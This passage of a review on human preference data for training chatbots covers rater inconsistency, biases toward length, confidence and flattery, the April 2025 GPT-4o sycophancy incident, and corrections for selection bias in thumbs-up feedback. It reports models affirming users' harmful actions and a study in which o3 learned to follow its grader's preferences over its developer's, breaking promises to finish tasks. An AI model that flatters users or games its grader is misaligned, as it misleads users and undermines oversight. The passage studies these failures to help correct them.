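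The more consistent half of the raters gave mean ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The other result is that filtering raters by consistency can flip a prompt's majority harm label. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with draws from the whole pool, draws from only the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and draws from only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The paper reports that filtering flips the label for 18.6% of prompts, which seems to add the two together, in which case filtering out inconsistent raters flips about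 11%. Drawing from a random half of the raters would presumably flip some borderline prompts too.

The examples of people contradicting themselves are therefore stronger evidence than the main numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### The form of the question

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people can reverse a preference when the question changes form. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a bet with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

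*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of rating answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Some raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, and others saw two answers side by side and chose one or called them equal. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs.

That figure overstates how often the two methods contradicted each other. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen with a seven-point scale. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both produced a winner. Bansal and colleagues also used separate groups of 13 people for the two tasks, so some of these reversals must be ordinary disagreement between people. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did both tasks, was inconsistent on 58% of pairs and reversed its preference on about 9%.

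Raters' explanations for a few of the conflicts showed that the two groups valued different things. In one case, raters choosing between two answers liked one for its density and found the other dull, while raters scoring the first answer marked it down for being dense.

Whether people judged answers by choosing or by rating also affected which training data seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people judged the results by choosing, the model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points, and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the model trained on choices and 5.0 with the model trained on ratings.

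### Strained raters and careless users

A rater's judgement may also change with fatigue, stress or hours of reading about abuse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit for such effects but present no data. They hypothesise that strained raters favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice.

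Moods that vary at random average out like any other error. A lasting shift in one direction doesn't, even if every rater works independently. If a fraction f of the choices come from raters in a strained state, and that state changes the probability of picking an answer by δ, then

observed probability = original probability + f × δ

With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, a 50% preference for the more soothing answer becomes 53%, which raises its Bradley–Terry reward by 0.12 relative to the other answer. Training can magnify the shift. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by e^(0.12/λ), or about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

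Shared working conditions also make raters' judgements correlated, which makes the average less certain but leaves its bias unchanged. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

All these values are illustrative. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material. Little of it concerns choosing between chatbot answers. The proposed pilot study would look for signs of the effect in models' answers, so it couldn't show that the raters' state was the cause. Showing that would require records of individual raters or an experiment that varied their working conditions.

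Ordinary users raise a different problem, because a chatbot company can't make them concentrate. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider users who see two answers and click on one. They suggest taking the answers from two different models, one known to be stronger, and modelling each user's choices as

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one (η = 0.5) 62%, and one who clicks at random (η = 0) 50%. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then infers each user's attentiveness from their choices.

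Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on the choices, with and without the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. In four comparisons, removing those users raised the model's win rate over its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike, and filtering didn't help.

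The method assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time would therefore appear to click at random. Cai and Li acknowledge that a user with μ = 0.6 and full attention produces the same pattern as one with μ = 1 and an attentiveness of 0.2. They suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account. In the main experiment, one reward model determined the preferences of every attentive simulated user, so no careful user had unusual preferences that the method could mistake for inattention.

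### Keeping or dropping unstable judgements

One could reply to Ghafouri and colleagues that an unstable choice can still give a usable probability. If a rater picks message A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model converts that into a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. They agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, but object that the same model would also learn from non-attitudes and from choices that depend on wording or order.

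Purely random non-attitudes do limited damage to choices. If 40% of choices are random and the rest favour A by 75 to 25, A still wins 65% of the time, though the gap in log-odds shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. Choices that follow wording or order are worse, because they can favour the wrong answer. Developers can randomise the order, as the *LLMAdBench* team did, but randomising every feature of the wording is harder.

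Another objection is that dropping inconsistent raters can remove some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of this in PluriHarms, where age, education, ethnicity and politics barely predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio, but that analysis included only 97 raters. A filter can also remove a point of view even if it doesn't disproportionately remove any demographic group, and by their figures, the raters they would drop are more permissive than the rest.

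Other filters more clearly risk removing people whose judgments differ from the rest. In an experiment on image generation, *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* kept only people whose stated probabilities of preferring X to Y and Y to X didn't add up to much more than 1. That left 29 of 60 raters and made the measured preferences stronger. But such a test of numeracy could easily screen out people with less schooling, who in PluriHarms tended to rate requests as more harmful.

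Data filters have affected some groups more than others. One dataset maker interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites filters that excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates. Neither involved filtering raters, so the two cases show only that a quality check can be biased without anyone intending it.

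The risk is greatest when researchers judge raters by their agreement with others. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that the creators of three datasets excluded annotators whose decisions were inconsistent with other annotators' decisions. This could exclude someone with a stable minority opinion, even if they gave the same answer every time they were shown the same item.

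## Biases that raters share and graders copy

Raters can be consistent, agree with one another, and still prefer the worse answer. Researchers have found that raters share a preference for long answers, confident answers, and answers that agree with the person asking. Raters probably rely on these features because they often accompany good answers and are easier to notice than quality.

### Length

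Thorough answers are usually longer than superficial ones, so length is a reasonable first clue to quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5. The crowdworkers preferred longer answers until the length made them repetitive, but this may be because the longer answers contained more information.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated length from content by editing answers. A language model padded an answer with redundant phrases, then rewrote the padded version concisely. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. They made 100 such pairs for each of five features and took a majority vote of three people on each pair. The reward models and graders they tested preferred the padded answer 60.1% of the time and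 the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time.

Some of this bias comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, annotators choosing between a structured and an unstructured answer picked the structured one 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. Even a preference that weak can have a large effect. A reward model that learned it exactly would add ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to the score of an answer with jargon, so it would always score that answer higher than an otherwise equal one without jargon.

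The simplest correction is to charge for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At λ = 8, the strongest penalty they tried, an answer gains about 2.7 points by losing 34 tokens.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
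| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers got shorter, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, while reward models tend to score the resulting confident tone favourably. They call it "reward bias substitution" when removing one bias from the reward shifts the pressure of training onto another.

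### A confident tone

Readers notice tone immediately, but checking a fact takes time. Hosking and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked specific errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table excludes answers in which the model refused.

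| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The researchers' exact error rates are uncertain because they come from 300 answers across five styles, and the researchers knew what they were looking for, which could have biased their counts. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, it is hard to explain a gap of 2.2% against 24.6% by any of these factors.

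Asking about accuracy separately from overall quality doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. These crowdworkers were asked separately, and their general impression still seems to have affected their accuracy ratings. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although a mismatch with the prompt doesn't make a statement false.

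Overall scores are an even worse guide to accuracy. Factual errors lowered them much less than refusals did, and they correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. Training on such scores could therefore teach a model to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than other models at the same perceived quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. They suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators, but didn't test whether that would help.

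### Agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to win approval by agreeing with or flattering the user. Raters may reward it because they enjoy being told they are right, or because they cannot tell that a persuasive, agreeable answer is wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study, looked for a bias towards sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

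Sharma and colleagues then tested responses to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong, each the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's supposed belief and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show how hard persuasive falsehoods are to spot rather than how much people enjoy agreement.

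*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, provides the best current evidence of sycophancy. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or other harms. One test, described in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models answered that they were not in 51% of cases.

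In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. After talking to the sycophantic one, people rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

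People aren't swayed by every kind of flattery. In the edited pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, the sycophantic version of an answer about exercise began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praised the "insightful question". Human raters chose such answers only about half the time. But the flattery was crude, and the raters were judging someone else's conversation. Telling someone that they handled an argument well is subtler and more welcome.

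Some direct evidence links sycophancy to later training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version that had gone through later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as shaky ones. But later training also includes imitating example answers, so human preferences may not be the whole cause. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and only some forms grew during that stage.

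Reward models probably contribute to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses prompts that each contain a mistaken belief. For each prompt, it compares 64 answers that agree with the belief to 64 that correct it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a substantial share of the prompts.

Removing this preference is difficult because users are often right. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to subtract the preference for agreement from reward models' internal signals. The researchers used only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. Even so, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Training with such a correction may therefore teach a model to resist users who are right.

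### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that went wrong in this way. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's fuller account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

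OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 30%, the frank answer's combined score is higher by 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18. If the weights are equal and the two rewards' scores stay the same, the flattering answer's combined score is higher by 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

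Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a process it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had published one 18 months earlier, so it had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

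Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, says that the team responsible for the model's tone called this version too sycophantic, and that management approved it anyway because users came back more often.

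On either account, OpenAI gave measured approval more weight than the testers' qualitative warning. The A/B test measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. A good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or just more flattering. The testers were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles, which made their unease more independent evidence. Their comment that the model "felt off" didn't show how serious the problem was, but it was a good reason to measure something new.

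By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In a second post, it said it would block launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception based on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an opt-in trial before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

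The promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence addresses the failure most directly. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may help less than it seems, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

### Attitudes that only some raters share

Almost anyone can mistake confidence for accuracy. Other biases depend on what a rater believes, and raters share them when the people hired mostly believe the same things.

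In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people in the US to rate how toxic social media posts were, and also asked about their politics and their views on race. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A moderation model trained mainly on these raters' labels would tend to let through abuse of Black people and flag Black people's ordinary speech.

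Correcting for each rater's severity can't fix this, because the same people were lenient about one kind of post and strict about the other. Raters' traits explained little of the variation in *PluriHarms*, but Sap and colleagues measured attitudes directly and chose posts where those attitudes were likely to matter.

It is also not always clear which labels are wrong. Raters who mark a dialect as toxic are misreading the language, and a developer could address this by telling them about the dialect. But when raters disagree over how offensive a joke is, there may be no correct answer, and then the result depends on whose judgement the developer wants the model to follow.

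### Preferences that graders add

Replacing raters with a grader doesn't remove these biases and can introduce new ones. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The five features tested, which included padding, flattery and vagueness, correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

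The reward models matched people's judgments more closely than the graders did on flattery, but much less closely on vagueness and jargon, where the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader's bias is just a stronger version of the raters' bias.

*From Constitutions to Control* describes a case with no human raters, in which Gemma, a Google model, compared answers under written principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. When the researchers fitted a rubric to Gemma's choices, sycophancy still had a positive weight, so telling a grader not to reward flattery evidently isn't enough to stop it.

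Suppose a user writes, "I was right to tell him he'll bounce back, wasn't I?" and a grader has to score the reply. The user hasn't yet said whether they prefer agreement or criticism. If the grader scores agreement higher, its own preference will enter training as though it were the user's.

### Learning to please the grader

A policy can learn these quirks one at a time, as each earns reward. It could also learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour which of the two it has learned, because a policy using the general strategy acts just like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

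Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate what a grader rewards from what a model's developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

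| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the late version followed the grader's supposed preference over the leadership's. The tendency to side with the grader also rose over training on a set of 14 coding evaluations, where the documents covered harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. The strength of the trend varied between tasks. Sensitivity to the preferences of users and developers changed comparatively little.

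Automatic graders supplied the rewards in this run, so the experiment doesn't show that human feedback has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might consider its grader on technical tasks and rely on cruder rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. But if a policy learns to anticipate its grader, correcting biases one by one becomes less useful, because the policy can look for those that remain.

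### How much the corrections achieve

Checking answers against facts works well for questions that have a factual answer. Sharma and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each of a set of misconceptions, then used different judges to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth still picked one about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers refuted the misconception. No such judge exists for tasks without a factual answer, such as writing a message to a friend who has lost his job.

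Another approach is to train the reward model not to reward the biased feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version was the rejected answer. This lowered disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and cut the average difference between how often models and people preferred the altered answers from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. General accuracy held up, but most of the disagreement remained.

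Separate criteria make a bias visible, since anyone can see a positive weight on sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a version of the rubric in which undesirable behaviours can't have a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy made the model's feedback on a piece of writing depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. A rubric can also leave out information that shouldn't count, such as gender, which makes it harder for the reward model to learn a bias from the labels. Both defences require someone to anticipate the bias.

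Length corrections can fail even when they do very well on the standard check. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method on five reward models. Across all the answers in one test set, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. Methods like GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the policy would learn from this new bias.

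More generally, they prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere. Suppose a corrected reward model overrates confident bluffing, but none of the test answers bluff. Training does no harm if the policy never bluffs either, but makes bluffing common if the policy bluffs occasionally. The test score is the same in both cases.

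Developers therefore have to train a policy against the corrected reward, or at least use it to select among a policy's answers, and then check what else changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together, since these can be linked in unexpected ways. In nearly 14,400 answers to Reddit posters whom the community had judged to be at fault, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in Lamparth and colleagues' own training run. Tracking all three features still can't rule out a shift to a bias that wasn't measured.

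## Selection bias: who gives feedback, and on which answers

Most people never leave feedback, and the judgements a developer collects can differ systematically from the ones nobody recorded. The resulting error is called selection bias, and it can make the average rating wrong even when every rating is sincere and well founded. It differs from rater bias, which distorts the judgement itself, as when a rater misses a factual error because the answer sounds confident.

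Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 interactions in a day and satisfies the user in 800 of them. Satisfied users rarely click a feedback button, and dissatisfied users click one ten times as often.

| | Interactions | Share who click | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 800 | 1% | 8 thumbs up |
| Dissatisfied | 200 | 10% | 20 thumbs down |

The developer sees 28 votes, 8 of them positive, and calculates an approval rate of 29%, but the true rate is 80%. As with rater bias, collecting more votes doesn't help, because ten such days would still give 29%.

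Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a judgement going unrecorded depends on the judgement itself. Here it depends on the user's satisfaction, which the developer can't see when the user doesn't vote. If every interaction had the same chance of a vote, the votes would be a small but fair sample. If the chance depended only on something the developer records, such as the topic, the developer could adjust for it.

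### Who responds

Votes are scarce even among people who use a tool for work. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 software developers using Google's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Feedback was more common in the wording of follow-up messages, with about 7% of turns sounding negative and 1% positive.

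Follow-up messages also have gaps. About a third of the conversations consisted of a single request, so they had no follow-up to analyse. Conversations that sounded negative lasted about 10 turns and neutral ones about 4, so a method that learns from replies gets more material from conversations that are going badly. People who later stopped using the assistant had also sounded slightly more negative than those who stayed. The correlation was weak (0.15), but if unhappy users tend to leave, later feedback will come disproportionately from people the assistant suits.

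Positive feedback sometimes outnumbers complaints. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, sampled 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs up.

Written comments probably come from a narrower group of people than clicks do. In a survey of 526 people for *Constraining Participation* (2024), about 400 said they had used ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, but only about 150 said they had written a comment.

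People also choose which of their opinions to report. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments with satisfaction scores in two product surveys. Positive comments were a good sign of high satisfaction, but negative comments were a poor sign of low satisfaction, because many people who rated the product highly used the comment box to report faults they wanted fixed. A developer who scored only the comments would underestimate how much those people liked the product.

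### Weighting votes by the chance of getting them

If the developer in the first example knew how likely each user was to vote, the correction would be simple. One in 100 satisfied users votes, so each thumbs up stands for 100 satisfied users. One in 10 dissatisfied users votes, so each thumbs down stands for 10 dissatisfied users. The 8 thumbs up then represent 800 interactions and the 20 thumbs down represent 200, which gives the correct 80%.

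This is inverse-propensity weighting, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. The propensity e_i is the probability that interaction i produces feedback. Let R_i be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let Y_i be 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. The estimate for N interactions is

estimated satisfaction = (1/N) × Σ_i (R_i × Y_i / e_i)

R_i equals 1 with probability e_i, so the average of R_i / e_i is e_i / e_i = 1. Over many repetitions, the estimate therefore averages to the mean of Y_i over all interactions, including those that received no feedback.

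Weighting makes the estimate noisier. A ninth thumbs up would raise it from 80% to 90%. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of by 1,000 would limit the rise to 82% but introduce a small bias. The method also needs every propensity to be above zero, because weighting can't correct for a group that never votes.

The same weights can be used in training. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes, using estimated propensities to reweight the examples. They report large gains on safety tests, but any errors in the estimated propensities carry over into the weights.

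### Why the votes can't supply the weights

The developer of a real chatbot wouldn't know that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users vote. The same 28 votes would result if only 400 users were satisfied, 2% of them voted, and 3.3% of the 600 dissatisfied users voted. Satisfaction would then be 40% instead of 80%, but the developer's records would be the same.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain the difficulty as a shortage of equations. If q is the share of satisfied users, r₊ their response rate and r₋ the response rate of dissatisfied users, then on average

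thumbs up = N × q × r₊

thumbs down = N × (1 − q) × r₋

That makes two equations with three unknowns. Dividing one by the other, and writing κ for the ratio r₋ / r₊, gives

q = κ / (κ + thumbs down / thumbs up)

In the example, there are 2.5 thumbs down for every thumbs up, and the answer depends entirely on κ.

| How many times as likely dissatisfied users are to vote (κ) | Satisfaction that fits the 28 votes |
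|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 1.67 | 40% |
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 80% |

Without any assumption about κ, the developer knows only that at least 8 users were satisfied and at least 20 weren't, so the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8% to 98%.

The formula also shows that Claude's approval rate, 79.8% thumbs up, is a poor measure of user satisfaction by itself. If dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, that rate would mean that about 98% of users were satisfied. If satisfied users were four times as likely to vote, it would mean that about 50% were.

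A developer could work out the satisfaction rate with one fact from outside the votes. For example, if the developer knew that 1% of satisfied users vote, 8 thumbs up would mean that 800 users were satisfied. The developer could also have raters judge a random sample of interactions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest this as a check on corrected estimates. If raters judged 80 out of 100 answers satisfactory, the estimate would be 80%, typically off by about 4 points, and the developer could use it to calculate the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. However, outside raters have to guess whether someone else was satisfied.

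### Correcting by topic

Developers often know what each interaction was about, and response rates can differ a lot between topics. In this second invented example, people vote much more often on coding answers than on recipes.

| Topic | Interactions | Votes | Positive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Recipes | 800 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Coding accounts for a fifth of the interactions but four-fifths of the votes. Weighting each topic's approval rate by its share of interactions gives

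0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 90% = 77%

Pollsters use the same arithmetic to reweight a sample by age or education. It is inverse-propensity weighting with one propensity per topic. The response rate is 20% for coding and 1.25% for recipes, so each coding vote counts for 5 interactions and each recipe vote for 80. Most of the estimate therefore depends on ten recipe users, and it would fall from 77% to 69% if one more of them had voted thumbs down instead of up.

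The correction assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote. This is doubtful, since a programmer whose code crashes has more reason to vote than one whose code runs. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to vote as satisfied ones in both topics, actual satisfaction would be 50% for coding and 96% for recipes, or 87% overall. Dividing the topics more finely helps only if the finer topics capture people's reasons for voting.

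Comparisons between topics are risky too. *Working with AI* (2025), which used votes from users of Microsoft's Copilot to see which work activities AI handles well, warns that people who do some tasks may be more critical than people who do others. The study therefore also used a language model to judge whether Copilot had completed each user's task. That check doesn't depend on who votes, but it is still subject to the model's own biases.

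Response rates can also change over time, so weights that are right one month could be wrong the next. The share of thumbs up in the Claude sample rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while software development's share of the rated interactions fell. Better models or a change in who votes could explain both changes. *Who's in Charge?* notes that as basic failures become rarer, there may be fewer complaints about them, leaving other kinds of conversation over-represented.

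### A test with simulated voters

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. They treated a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a satisfied user, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated votes:

1. An algorithm sorted 5,000 prompts into 18 topics. About half the prompts fitted none of them, and the researchers dropped these.
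2. Each topic got a random response rate for satisfied users, between 2% and 12%.
3. Each topic also got a random κ, between 1 and a maximum that the researchers varied.
4. The simulated users voted at those rates, always honestly.

Their preferred method estimates satisfaction and both response rates for each topic. It makes up for the missing equation by starting from a prior, a rough expectation that the votes can revise. The prior puts the response rate of satisfied users at around 7% and κ at around 2.5, but allows both to vary widely. It doesn't assume any particular level of satisfaction.

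| Highest possible κ | Error with no correction | Error after correcting by topic | Error with the prior on response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives the uncorrected error as 25 to 43 points, but the results show a range of 2.5 to 43. With a maximum κ of 10, four other statistical models that lacked the informative prior were off by 22 to 33 points. Three greatly underestimated satisfaction, while the fourth overcorrected and estimated it at 85%.

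The prior clearly helped when dissatisfied users voted more often than satisfied ones, but when both were equally likely to vote, as in the first row, it raised the error from 2.5 points to 12.5. It worked best in the middle two rows, where the typical κ was about 1.7 and 3.2, fairly close to the assumed 2.5.

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with a maximum κ of 10. The method's 95% interval contained the true rate every time, but it was typically 40 points wide. A model that corrected only by topic gave intervals about 6 points wide, none of which contained the true rate.

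A real developer would have trouble finding such a good prior. It was centred on 7%, which was also the average response rate for satisfied users in the simulation. Dividing the number of thumbs up by that rate gives the number of satisfied users, so a good guess at the rate gives a good estimate of that number.

For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading the numbers of thumbs up and down off a dashboard and assuming that about half of users are satisfied, which makes κ equal to the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up. But putting this κ back into the formula for q gives 50%, whatever the votes were. In the example with 28 votes, the central estimate would be 50% whether the true value was 80% or 40%. They argue that the prior is loose enough to absorb the error. A loose prior justifies a wide interval, but it doesn't make the central estimate more informative.

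They also cite a deployed system where estimated satisfaction was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. A gap that large is plausible, but the 83% comes from the correction, so it can't be used as evidence that the correction was right.

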